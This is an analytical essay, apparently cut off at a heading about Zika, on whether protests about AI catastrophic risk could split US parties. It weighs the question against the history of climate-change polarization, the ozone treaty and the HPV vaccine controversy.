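# Does protest about AI risk turn it into a partisan issue?

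## What is the worry that protest could turn AI risk into a party issue?

AI risk is the danger that advanced artificial intelligence escapes human control or causes a catastrophe. People who work on it usually treat it separately from nearer harms, such as job losses or pollution from data centers. For years they stayed mostly out of public view, doing research inside AI companies, advising governments and working at think tanks. Since 2023 a few groups have also held street protests about it.

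Some people who share the protesters' fears about AI wish they would not protest. They worry that protest will divide the parties over AI, until voters' opinions of the danger follow from their party and no law on it can pass. In the United States, Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about AI in 2025. In November of that year, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) described the opposition to the president's AI policy as coming from both parties. Action on climate change also had support in both parties before the issue came to divide them.

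### The groups that protest

PauseAI began in 2023 as an online chat server and now has national groups in more than fifteen countries. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, call for a pause on the development of advanced general-purpose AI under a binding international treaty. An earlier plan, from PauseAI (2024), applied the pause to systems more powerful than GPT-4, a level every leading model has long since passed, and proposed an international agency to approve large training runs. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership, though the shared name makes that hard for outsiders to see.

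Stop AI campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because an activist, reportedly a senior member of the group, had purportedly made a threat. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

Stop the AI Race has a narrower demand. It wants the chief executive of every major AI lab to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major lab credibly does the same. Sloan, in *stop ai march*, says he joined the march partly because that condition is clear. The crowds vary in size. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, reported that hundreds of people walked from OpenAI's office to those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in July 2026, while Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted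 about two dozen at a September rally. People also come for different reasons. At the group's March 2026 protest, several speakers talked about chatbots that encourage teenagers to kill themselves, but most of the people Understanding AI's reporter talked with seemed mainly afraid of AI taking over the world (*Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*).

### The worry as five claims

Stated loosely, the worry is hard to check. It becomes easier as a chain of five claims, each of which could turn out false:

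1. Protest raises the salience of AI risk.
2. Attention shows the public who the activists are.
3. Party leaders and partisan media take sides.
4. Voters follow their side.
5. Divided parties block policy.

Salience is how prominent an issue is in public attention. Pollsters measure it, for example, by the share of people who name the issue among the country's main problems. AI was salient by the midterm elections of November 2026. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined AI with data centers, which many towns were fighting for local reasons, so the poll doesn't show how much of the 56% had to do with loss of control. Nor does it show that marches of a few hundred people made the issue prominent. Supporting the first claim would require evidence that protests caused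 attention to rise.

The second claim concerns what people learn once they are paying attention. A voter who has never thought about AI risk has no opinion of the people who warn about it, and a protest shows that voter who they are, what they demand and who their allies are. For example, a national walkout on October 20, 2026 called for a "freeze" on AI. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed Stop the AI Race as a partner beside the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and other organisations, most of them progressive. A Republican reading that list could make a fair guess at how the organisers vote. Few Republicans will have read it, so the claim depends on how much of this reaches people through the news and whether they care.

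Next, leaders and media have to take sides, and some commentators already have. On the conservative site HotAir, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Welborn, 2026) called a small September protest contrived. The same week, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) described a wave of social media accounts accusing people who warn about AI of running a paid campaign for left-wing or globalist ends. It reported that this argument had won over several politicians and reached the White House. Johnston thinks industry insiders and political groups did much of the promoting. If so, the protesters were a target of the side-taking and not necessarily its cause.

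But the sorting was far from complete. That same month, Nicastro (2026) called a political response to AI increasingly urgent in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, published in *The American Conservative*. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, complained that neither party would campaign on the public's mistrust of the AI labs. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the broadcaster NPR, described a range of competing factions rather than two camps.

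The fourth claim rests on party cues. A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leading figures stand, which voters use to form their own views. Relying on cues is sensible, since hardly anyone has time to study AI and following a trusted senator's position takes little effort. An out-group cue comes from the side a voter opposes and can push that voter the other way. A Democratic senator who speaks at a rally might therefore make Republicans less supportive of the cause before any Republican leader has commented on it.

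If voters do follow their side, it should show up in the partisan gap, which is the difference in percentage points between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer to a survey question. Partisan polarization here means the widening of that gap over time, so a fifteen-point gap that hasn't changed in a decade is a disagreement between the parties but not polarization.

The last claim connects public opinion to lawmaking. Most bills need sixty votes to get through the US Senate, and one party seldom has that many. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* recounts an example of what broad support can achieve. In 2025, ninety-nine senators voted to remove a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, after opposition that included the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. Such a vote is hard to imagine after partisan capture, when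 people identify an issue so closely with one party that supporters of the other reject it for that reason.

The worry is right only if all five claims are true, so it can be unlikely even if each claim is likely. As an illustration, if each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 0.8^5, or about 33%.

AI could become a party issue without any protest. Leaders can take sides and voters can follow them, and a president's alliance with the industry or a well-funded advertising campaign might be enough to start this. Anyone who simply wants AI to stay out of party politics therefore still has reason to worry, even if protesters aren't the cause.

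### Who holds the worry and who disputes it

Leicht, who writes on AI policy, made the best-known case against a popular movement for AI safety in September 2025, and party division is only part of it. Leicht argues that such a movement can grow only by drawing on other grievances, such as fear for jobs or dislike of big technology companies, which may then come to dominate it. Officials could also dismiss sincere public concern as astroturf, a campaign that a hidden sponsor organises or funds to look grassroots.

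The 2026 essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* comes closer to the worry about parties. It describes bipartisan support as an unstable equilibrium and says hostile interests will actively try to push the issue out of it. It criticizes safety advocates who also speak publicly about housing or the Middle East, because this gives those interests material to use. It does not object to political campaigning itself.

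Some protesters share this worry. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who came from environmental policy, told Transformer that climate change had become polarized in America and that "we need to avoid this outcome at all costs." A campaigner writing in *the current ai strategic landscape* thinks a split between left and right is almost inevitable and dreads it, but does not want to pose as a conservative to prevent it.

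On the other side, garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, grants that a more hostile right would be bad but denies that partisan support makes the right more hostile, at least on an issue as prominent and popular as regulating AI companies now is. garrison argues that embracing a popular cause makes a politician look better without making the cause look worse. The examples give this some support, but not much. President Trump retreated on tariffs under partisan attack, which is evidence that such attacks can move a president whose policy is unpopular. That bears on whether division blocks policy, but it doesn't show what Republican voters came to think of tariffs. The only example about voters is of right-wing users applauding Bernie Sanders's stand against Flock surveillance cameras, and people who chose to post may not be representative.

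Da Rui and Fournes accept that a mass movement could polarise if its leaders planned badly, and say they have built theirs to prevent this. Their main reply is that without a movement, a politician can be persuaded in private and still do nothing until voters seem to care. They draw this conclusion from a conference in Brussels, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them and asked for more public support. That is a reasonable point about incentives, but an encounter with a member of a multi-party parliament can't show how protest would affect a two-party system.

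### Danger, remedies and trust

Much of the argument about whether AI is "becoming partisan" conflates three different disagreements. Parties can disagree about whether AI is dangerous. They can agree that it is but disagree about what to do. They can also disagree about whom to trust, including which scientists to believe, whether the companies are honest, and whether the people raising the alarm have some other purpose.

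People can disagree about how to respond to AI risk without disagreeing about how dangerous AI is. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* points out that "regulate tech companies" sounds left-wing and "beat China" sounds right-wing. Yet someone terrified of losing control of AI could favour either. Gage describes a "Tech Right" of investors and executives who want a single federal law to override state laws because they think regulation entrenches the biggest firms and helps China. Someone could hold that position with almost any view of how dangerous AI is.

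The accusations that Johnston collected are mostly about trust. Leicht describes a similar distrust among senior officials in the Trump administration, who readily dismiss advice they can trace to the large funders of AI safety. Neither involves any finding about what AI systems can do. But the distrust can spread to the warnings themselves, because a listener who thinks someone paid for a warning has less reason to believe it.

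So a survey that asks only whether people are worried about AI could find no partisan gap even if the parties were far apart on a treaty or on who should enforce it. That disagreement can defeat a bill as easily as disagreement over whether to worry. When studying protest, trust is probably the first thing to measure, because people who see a march learn a lot about the marchers and very little about the design of a treaty.

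### A widening gap and a backlash

People who share this worry fear most that one party will turn against the whole idea of AI risk. A growing gap between the parties in polls is weaker evidence of that than it may look. The numbers below are invented, and the last column assumes parties of equal size.

| Invented case | Democrats concerned | Republicans concerned | Partisan gap | Both parties together |
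|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 40% | 0 points | 40% |
| Concern rises in both parties | 75% | 55% | 20 points | 65% |
| Backlash | 55% | 35% | 20 points | 45% |

Both outcomes are partisan polarization, and either could be reported as a "20-point gap". But in the first, concern rises in both parties, by 35 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, while in the backlash, Republican concern falls. A Republican senator has some reason to act if most voters in their party are concerned, but after a backlash the same senator can win applause by mocking the subject.

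Partisanship can still do harm when concern rises in both parties. If Republican concern rises from 40% to 55%, it might have matched the Democrats' 75% had no one tied the issue to their party. In that case, partisanship lowered Republican concern by twenty points, even though polls show only a rise. Or Republican concern might have stayed at 40% without the protest, and the noisy, lopsided attention was worth having. Polls taken before and after a protest can distinguish a widening gap from a backlash. Deciding between these two possibilities also requires an estimate of what Republicans would have thought without the protest, which is much harder to get.

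## How did climate change come to divide American parties?

Climate change is the usual example of an issue that both American parties once took seriously and that one of them now mostly dismisses. Pollsters have asked about it for more than thirty years, and political scientists have compared the answers with what politicians, companies and activists were doing at the time. The gap between the parties opened before climate protests became large, which suggests that protest did not cause it.

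### Thirty years of polls

American environmental politics began with wide agreement. In 1970 the Senate passed amendments to the Clean Air Act unanimously, and only one member of the House withheld support, according to Guber's *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2017). Later in the 1970s, Democrats were about ten percentage points more likely than Republicans to say that the government spent too little on the environment. Support then grew faster among Republicans, and the gap had closed by the end of the 1980s. These figures come from the General Social Survey, a long-running academic poll, as reported in AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*.

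Egan and Mullin (2023) write in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* that Republicans and Democrats showed similar interest and concern when climate change first drew political attention some thirty years earlier. Smith, Bognar and Mayer (2024), in *Polarisation of Climate and Environmental Attitudes in the United States, 1973-2022*, also date the growing division to the early 1990s. In 1997, Gallup started asking whether the effects of global warming had already begun. Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016) traced the answers by party up to 2016 in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* gives the figures for March 2026.

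| Year of poll | Democrats who say effects have begun | Republicans who say so | Partisan gap | Around the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52% | 48% | 4 points | Debate over the Kyoto treaty on emissions |
| 2001 | 61% | 49% | 12 points | President George W. Bush rejects the Kyoto treaty |
| 2006 | 70% | 45% | 25 points | Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 34 points | Last poll before Barack Obama's election |
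| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 points | Tea Party protests; a climate bill dies in the Senate |
| 2013 | 68% | 37% | 31 points | Climate rally of 35,000 in Washington |
| 2016 | 75% | 41% | 34 points | Obama's last year in office |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 points | President Trump's second term |

Until 2008 the gap grew mainly because Democrats became more convinced. The share of Democrats who were convinced rose by 24 points from 1997, while the Republican share fell by six. The Republican share then fell by 13 points in two years, which looks much more like a backlash. But the Democratic share also fell by six points in those years, during a deep recession, so party may not explain all of the Republican drop.

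Republicans lost trust in news coverage of climate change before they lost belief in the warming itself. Gallup also asks whether the news exaggerates the seriousness of the problem. The share of Republicans who thought so rose from 37% in 1997 to 59% in 2008, while their belief that warming had begun barely changed. Among Democrats, the share fell from 27% to 17% over the same period. By 2026, 71% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats thought the news exaggerated the problem.

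The size of today's partisan gap depends on the question. Resources for the Future's *Partisan Views* reports that in a 2024 survey, 92% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans thought human action was at least partly responsible for warming. Gallup asks whether human pollution is more to blame than natural changes. In 2026, 90% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans chose pollution, compared with 72% and 52% in 2001. A Republican who thinks humans are a minor cause would agree with most Democrats on the first question but not on the second. The parties are about as divided on policy as they are on Gallup's question. When Pew Research Center surveyed 3,524 adults in March 2026, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about climate change. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that this gap has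 been at least 51 points throughout the ten years Pew has asked the question.

### The big climate protests came later

On February 17, 2013, about 35,000 people gathered in Washington for what Dunlap and colleagues call the largest rally on global warming in US history. Activists had held smaller climate protests before then, but the gap between the parties had already reached 41 points by 2010, so mass protest can't have opened it.

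Protest might still have widened the gap later. The gap rose from 25 points in March 2012 to 31 a few weeks after the rally and 40 in March 2014. But 40 was no higher than in 2010, and by 2016 the gap was back to 34. Each poll reached about 1,000 adults, perhaps 300 from each party, so the gap could move by seven or eight points by chance. The rise from 34 points to 54 over the next decade is too large to be chance. Much larger marches and school strikes took place in those years, but Donald Trump also led the Republican Party, so these polls can't separate the effect of protest from the effect of his leadership.

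The sharpest fall in Republican belief in climate change coincided with street protests by conservatives, not climate activists. The Tea Party, a conservative movement against Obama's policies, held rallies across the country in 2009. Dunlap and colleagues describe part of the movement as astroturf, saying that groups with hidden funding, such as Americans for Prosperity, steered a more general anger toward the climate bill then before Congress. People who identified with the Tea Party were more sceptical about climate change than other Republicans, but that doesn't prove the rallies changed anyone's mind, since sceptics would have been more likely to join.

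The first Earth Day, in 1970, was a mass environmental protest that did not split the parties. Millions of people took part, and over the next six years Congress passed most of the country's main environmental laws with large majorities from both parties. According to Guber, public attention limited partisanship in those years because politicians were afraid to defy the public. Scholars at the time predicted that lawmakers would return to their parties' usual positions once attention faded and the costs became clear, and they did.

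This is close to the opposite of the worry about AI. But I would not rely on it heavily, because the parties of 1970 were much more mixed than today's. Southern Democrats were often more conservative than Northeastern Republicans, so voters could infer less about a senator's views from the senator's party.

### Industry-funded doubt

In 1989 fossil-fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition to oppose limits on emissions. It spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political donations. Conservative think tanks, some of which received money from the same industries, published little on climate before 1996 and a great deal afterward. They often argued that the science was uncertain and that cutting emissions would damage the economy. Conservative media, bloggers and a few dissenting scientists later joined the campaign, which Dunlap and colleagues consider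 a main cause of the split between the parties.

The campaign started before the gap between the parties appeared, so it could have caused the gap, but the polls fit that explanation less well. A central message of the campaign was that scientists disagreed about warming, yet the share of Republicans who thought most scientists believed in it rose from 42% in 1997 to 56% in 2001. It was still 54% in 2008, then fell to 38% in 2010. If the campaign was persuading Republican voters that scientists were divided, the effect took more than ten years to appear in the polls. The share of Republicans who blamed human activity for warming did fall earlier, from 53% in 2001 to 40% in 2008, so the campaign may have influenced that belief instead.

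Democrats watched many of the same news programmes as Republicans, so doubt about the science would be expected to reach them too. Egan and Mullin suggest two possible reasons why Republicans were more receptive to it. Republican voters more often live in places and work in jobs that depend on coal, oil and gas, and the proposed remedies were taxes and regulation, which conservatives already disliked. Egan and Mullin think the fossil fuel industry worked with the conservative movement for decades to turn that dislike into opposition to the science.

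Local interests as well as party affected how politicians voted. In 2009 the House passed the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped national emissions and let companies trade permits. More than one in six Democrats voted against it, many from places with carbon-heavy industries, and it passed only because some Republicans voted for it.

Money may have had more effect through politicians than through advertising. Dunlap and colleagues cite research on a network of conservative donors, led by Charles and David Koch, that funded Republican candidates and pushed them to take very conservative positions. If money worked mainly in this way, industry and Republican leaders are parts of one explanation, and it makes little sense to divide the blame between them.

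### Republican leaders

Some Republican politicians changed their position during their careers. James Inhofe of Oklahoma cosponsored a major expansion of the Clean Air Act in 1990. In 2015, as chairman of the Senate's environment committee, he threw a snowball on the Senate floor to mock the idea of global warming. Guber traces how the party shifted. Conservatives fought the Kyoto treaty through the 1990s, both on economic grounds and by attacking the science. By 2002, consultants were coaching Republican candidates on how to oppose climate policy without offending voters. When Mitt Romney, later the party's 2012 presidential candidate, accepted the basic science at a town hall meeting, he was warned that this was "political suicide". The party's 2016 platform called climate change "the triumph of extremism over common sense".

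That signal is clear enough for voters to follow, but the leaders did not all send it at once. The gap was already 34 points in 2008, when the Republican candidate for president was John McCain, who had cosponsored a bill to cap emissions. The warning to Romney shows that activists and primary voters also put pressure on politicians. Dunlap and colleagues note that political scientists still argue over which influence matters more.

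Better evidence comes from comparing people who follow politics closely with people who don't. Dunlap and colleagues found that the parties were further apart among college graduates than among people without degrees. In polls from 2009 to 2016, 64% of Democrats without a degree said warming had begun, as did 81% of those with one. For Republicans the figures were 35% and 36%, so the gap was 29 points among people without degrees and 45 points among graduates. This is evidence against the idea that Republicans doubted climate change because they knew little about it, since education should then have narrowed the gap. Among Republicans who said they understood the issue very well, 25% thought warming had begun, compared with 40% of those who said they didn't.

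Graphs by the political scientist Michael Tesler in The Monkey Cage's *You Want More Epistemic Closure?* (2011) had shown the same widening gap between liberals and conservatives as education increased. One possible explanation is that conservatives distrust scientists, and educated conservatives are better at finding reasons to. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (2017), Tesler tested this by comparing climate change with evolution, which many conservatives also reject despite a scientific consensus. A general distrust of science should produce a similar pattern on both subjects.

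The amount of political news conservatives followed was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it was unrelated to their doubts about evolution. Tesler's explanation is that politicians had made climate a party issue, so conservatives learned their side's position from the news, which was not how people came to reject evolution.

Tesler then looked for cases where the political messages differed but the science was the same. In the 1990s, before the media treated climate as a partisan subject, conservatives who paid close attention to politics were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. This is evidence against the idea that conservative values alone lead people to reject climate science. In surveys from many countries, the United States was the only one where interest in politics was associated with both more doubt among conservatives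 and more belief among liberals. In a national survey experiment, Americans were less sceptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but growing agreement in Congress about evolution made no difference.

I find the 1990s result the most persuasive of these because it rules out so many fixed differences between liberals and conservatives. The experiment is about a situation that has never existed, so it is weaker evidence of what real Republican leaders could achieve now. Conservatives who watch a lot of news hear Republicans dismiss climate change and Democrats promote it. Either could cause their doubt, and the comparison doesn't show which.

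### Backlash against Democrats

*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) argues that Republicans became sceptical about climate change largely in reaction to Democratic politicians, whose support for climate action led Republicans to see it as a Democratic cause.

They first needed a single measure of climate scepticism over time. No pollster had asked the same question often enough, so they combined nearly 200 polls into a quarterly series from 2001 to 2014 and a yearly one from 1986 to 2014. Then they used a computer to search news coverage of climate change for party cues, meaning what Democratic and Republican leaders were telling the public, and for other things that might have increased scepticism. With both records, a researcher can test whether the cues changed before public opinion did, or whether politicians were reacting to voters who had already changed their minds.

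Changes in scepticism about climate change were associated with party cues, and cues from Democrats mattered most, even among Republican supporters. This suggests that a Democratic leader could make Republicans more sceptical even if no Republican leader attacked the science.

It is hard to tell from time series like these whether Democratic speeches make people more sceptical. Democrats talk about climate most when a treaty or a bill is at stake, which is also when industry spends the most and Republican activists are busiest. A rise in scepticism after a burst of Democratic speeches might come from any of these. Even a cue that reliably comes before a change in opinion could be an early sign of the political fight rather than the cause of the change.

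Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants were randomly assigned to see different cues, so the groups differed only by chance beforehand, which avoids the problem of everything happening at once. They take the experiment and the time series together as evidence that voters react against cues from the opposing side. However, people on Mechanical Turk are not a representative sample of Americans, and reading one message in a survey is very different from hearing Al Gore on the news for twenty years.

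Gallup's polls partly support this account. Gore's film came out in 2006 and does not seem to have set off a strong backlash right away. The share of Republicans who said warming had begun went from 45% that March to 46% in 2007 and 42% in 2008, while the share who thought the news exaggerated it rose more steadily, from 52% to 59%. The large drop in belief came between 2008 and 2010, when Democrats held the White House and both houses of Congress and were trying to pass a climate law. Republicans may be more alarmed by the prospect of Democrats passing a tax or a cap on emissions than by a Democrat's film.

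But the cues in the study came from politicians, whose parties are publicly known. A protester sends a party cue only if people think they know how the protester votes.

### The environmentalists' choice of allies

Jeffrey Heninger is more hopeful about movements. His report on this history for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that the split was avoidable and that environmentalists helped to cause it.

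The argument that this division was avoidable rests on comparisons between issues, countries and decades. In a 2023 Gallup survey covering 24 issues, three of the five widest gaps between the parties were on the environment, so the general rise in partisanship can't be the whole explanation. Other countries are less divided on these questions, including France and South Korea, whose politics are also bitterly partisan. The Republican Party already favoured small government in the 1980s, when its voters were becoming more supportive of environmental spending, so its ideology can't explain why they turned against that spending a decade later. Heninger concludes that the division depended on particular people's decisions.

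According to the summary in *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, climate scientists and environmentalists chose to seek alliances with Democratic politicians in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still willing to listen. Badly designed proposals in the 1990s then gave fossil-fuel companies a chance to win those Republicans over.

Some of the history fits. Gore led hearings in the early 1980s against the Reagan administration's cuts to climate research, and remained the best-known politician on the subject for decades. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that had mostly kept out of party contests, endorsed Bill Clinton and Gore in 1992. In 1993 the new administration proposed an energy tax that covered nuclear and hydroelectric power as well as coal, but had to abandon it. In 1997 the Senate voted unanimously against any treaty that limited emissions from rich countries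 alone. The administration still signed the Kyoto treaty, which limited only rich countries' emissions, but never sent it to the Senate. In surveys taken before and after the 1997 debate, strong Democrats moved toward the administration's position and strong Republicans moved away from it, while overall opinion hardly changed.

But Gore and Clinton did most of these things. They had their own reasons for taking up the issue, and activists had no veto over the energy tax or the terms of a treaty. To show that environmentalists chose badly, Heninger would need evidence that they turned down Republicans who were ready to help, and there is very little. It isn't obvious who the Republican counterpart to Gore would have been, or what environmentalists could have offered in return.

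Heninger also argues by elimination, rejecting a list of structural causes until only individual choices are left. But a conflict of interests could explain the timing just as well. Fossil-fuel companies had little to fear from climate policy in the 1980s, when it consisted mostly of research and conferences. Once governments proposed serious limits, the companies had reason to look for a party that would protect them, and the Republicans were the natural choice. The party may have disliked regulation no more than before, but it was now being asked to accept more of it. If so, environmentalists could have kept Republican support only by asking for less.

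It is also unclear whether both parties would have supported climate policy if it had not become partisan. Without Gore, perhaps neither party would have done much. Gore lost the 2000 presidential election by a few hundred votes in Florida, and if he had won, the alliance with Democrats might now look like a good decision.

I think nothing about global warming itself forced American conservatives to doubt it. Tesler's finding about attentive conservatives in the 1990s supports this independently of Heninger's history. Making friends in both parties early takes little effort and might help, but the claim that environmentalists could have prevented the split this way is a guess.

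### Ozone and other countries

Damage to the ozone layer is the closest thing to a control for climate change. Scientists warned that invisible gases were harming the whole planet, the news covered the warnings heavily, and the remedy was a treaty that restricted what companies could sell. Reagan supported that treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the Senate ratified it unanimously. The 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, which also dealt with ozone, passed the Senate with 89 votes and the House by 401 to 25.

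Many Americans confused ozone depletion with climate change. In a 2000 survey that Guber cites, 54% wrongly believed that a hole in the atmosphere caused the greenhouse effect. So comparing the science is unlikely to be why people accepted action on ozone but divided over climate.

The ozone case shows that a frightening scientific warning can become prominent, and lead to international regulation, without dividing Congress the way climate did. It is less helpful for choosing between the explanations, because too much else was different. A small number of companies made the harmful gases and could sell substitutes for them, whereas the whole economy ran on coal and oil. Republican leaders supported the ozone treaty, but it was also much cheaper than a climate treaty. Votes in Congress also don't measure how far apart Republican and Democratic voters were.

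Comparisons between countries draw on more data. AI Impacts relies on a 2021 Pew survey of 17 rich countries, which asked people whether they would change how they live and work to reduce the effects of climate change. The gap between left and right was almost twice as large in the United States as in any other country surveyed. There was no significant gap in Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore.

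Caldwell, Cohen and Vivyan (2024), in *Long-run trends in partisan polarization of climate policy-relevant attitudes across countries*, used surveys of 36 countries from 1993, 2000, 2010 and 2020. For each country and year, they calculated how much of the variation in people's answers could be explained by which party they supported. A score of zero would mean that knowing a person's party doesn't help predict their view of climate change. The score for concern about climate change started low and stayed low in 22 countries, but rose in the other 14, including Britain, France and Spain. Those three are therefore poor examples of countries that avoided partisan division over climate change, although Japan and Taiwan still look like good ones.

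The steepest rises were in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. By the most recent survey, people in these three countries were more divided by party on climate than on economic questions, such as whether the government should reduce income differences. Australia has a large coal industry and New Zealand does not, so fossil fuels can't be the only cause.

Caldwell and colleagues also tested whether free-market beliefs caused the divide. If they did, climate opinion should have become linked to people's economic views about as fast as to their party. That happened in the United States, Canada and Spain. In most of the other countries where the parties diverged, the link to party grew considerably faster. Economic ideology therefore remains a plausible explanation for the American split, and Heninger was probably too quick to dismiss it, though it can't explain the split in most of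 the other countries.

In much of Western Europe, the division over climate change came mostly from supporters of green and right-wing populist parties, while the big parties stayed closer together. In the English-speaking countries, supporters of the main parties moved apart. Only two parties can win in the United States, so it had no small party to absorb the disagreement.

In Britain, Guber reports, Conservatives and Liberal Democrats supported a Labour government's climate policies between 2006 and 2010. That consensus weakened in the following years, amid cuts to public spending and the rise of the UK Independence Party. In the last British survey that Caldwell and colleagues had, the party divide over climate concern was more than three-quarters as large as the divide over economics. They had no British survey from 2020, so their figures can't show whether voters moved further apart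 as party leaders did. When a Conservative government delayed some of its climate measures in 2023, it complained about the cost but said it was still committed to fighting climate change.

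## Why did some vaccines divide the parties and others not?

The causes of the party split over climate change are hard to separate because so much else in American politics changed at the same time. Vaccines are easier to compare because most childhood shots went for years without either party taking an interest, while a few set off political fights. When two similar vaccines have different political histories, the way each one reached the public may explain the difference.

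### HPV and hepatitis B

Human papillomavirus (HPV) is a very common sexually transmitted infection and the main cause of cervical cancer. In June 2006 the Food and Drug Administration approved Gardasil, a vaccine against it made by the drug company Merck. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) soon recommended it for girls aged 11 and 12. Three months after the approval, Michigan legislators introduced a bill to require it for girls entering sixth grade. Twenty-three more states and the District of Columbia considered something similar, according to *Controversy Undermines Support For State Mandates On The Human Papillomavirus Vaccine* (Gollust, Dempsey and colleagues, 2010). Only Virginia and the District passed a law.

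Like HPV, hepatitis B spreads through sex and can cause cancer. The CDC recommended vaccinating all children against it in the 1990s, and states began requiring the vaccine for school without political controversy, according to *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (Kahan, 2013). About 90% of children were still getting the hepatitis B vaccine while legislators fought over the HPV vaccine. By 2013, only 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed their HPV shots.

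Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how people judge risks, thinks the difference comes from how the two vaccines were introduced. Normally the CDC recommends a vaccine, state health officials add it to a list, and parents first hear about it from a pediatrician they trust. Merck wanted to establish Gardasil before a rival could sell its own HPV vaccine, so it asked for a fast-track review, which the government reserves for treatments of serious diseases. Cervical cancer qualified, but this meant the vaccine was at first for girls only. Merck then paid for a national campaign to get state legislatures to require it.

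*A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) describes how Merck's campaign for its HPV vaccine went wrong. Merck paid for lobbying by Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. This provoked religious conservatives. Merck also agreed to give large campaign contributions to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, whom many of those conservatives admired. Perry ordered schools to require the vaccine. Journalists found out about the money, the Texas legislature repealed the order before anyone had received a shot under it, and Merck gave up the campaign. By then many parents had come across the vaccine in political news, sometimes under headlines about promiscuity.

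Kahan explains the result by what he calls cultural cognition. People tend to match their view of a risk to that of people like them, because disagreeing is uncomfortable and they might lose friends. This usually does no harm, since the experts different groups trust mostly agree. It divides people once a position becomes a sign of belonging to one group. Religious conservative groups had publicly promised not to oppose Gardasil's approval as long as vaccination wasn't mandatory, so Kahan has some reason to blame the campaign rather than the vaccine.

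But the two vaccines differed in other ways. The CDC began recommending the hepatitis B shot for newborns in 1991, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Although Public Overwhelmingly Supports Hepatitis B Vaccine for a Newborn, Partisan Differences* (2025). Parents of a newborn have little reason to think about the child's future sex life, and babies can catch hepatitis B from their mothers at birth. Kahan and Landrum compare the shots given to adolescents, which is fairer, but only the HPV shot was limited to girls. Comparing one pair of vaccines can't show how much of the fight came from the mandates and how much from offering the shot only to girls.

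It is also unclear how far the HPV vaccine divided the parties. Michele Bachmann, a fellow Republican, attacked Perry's order during the 2011 presidential primary. Kahan's studies of the vaccine grouped people by their values, such as their attitude to traditional gender roles, not by party.

### Political conflict in the news

Gollust and colleagues tested whether hearing about controversy is enough to make a policy less popular. In the summer of 2009 they gave 598 American adults one of two invented news reports about a bill to require the HPV vaccine. One said politicians and medical experts supported it, and the other said they disagreed, without giving the opponents' reasons. Support for requiring the vaccine was 37.3% among people who read the first report and 22.8% among those who read the second. Support for vaccines in general was about the same in both groups.

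That is a large effect for a few sentences. But nobody in the study read a neutral report, so the first report may have caused part of the difference by making the policy more popular. The published results also aren't broken down by party, so support might have fallen equally among Republicans and Democrats.

Fowler and Gollust (2015), in *The Content and Effect of Politicized Health Controversies*, examined political conflict in news coverage of the HPV mandates and of a 2009 dispute over breast cancer screening. Neither story began as a political one, but once reporters had covered politicians arguing, they kept mentioning the argument. The number of stories about screening fell within a week, yet six in ten of the later stories mentioned the political controversy.

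Fowler and Gollust then ran an experiment on news about the HPV vaccine, which they summarised for The Society Pages (2015). People who first learned of the political conflict from what they read became less supportive of vaccines in general. People who read only about a medical dispute did not become distrustful. Fowler and Gollust also found that support for mandates was lower in states where coverage was more political. This is weaker evidence, because reporters may write more about conflict in places where many people already oppose a mandate. Coverage without political conflict was associated with higher support, so publicity alone did not seem to be the problem.

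In a later experiment, *Effects of politicized media coverage*, Fowler, Nagler and colleagues (2022) showed 3,012 adults news about either the HPV vaccine or masks against COVID-19. Some versions added controversy, scientific uncertainty or conflict between the parties. All of these versions made people more upset and confused, but did not change their opinions about policy. By the summer of 2020, people may have heard so much political argument about health that one more article made little difference. The evidence that political news makes a health policy less popular is mixed, and a policy can lose support without the parties disagreeing more about it.

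### Linking Zika to climate change and immigration

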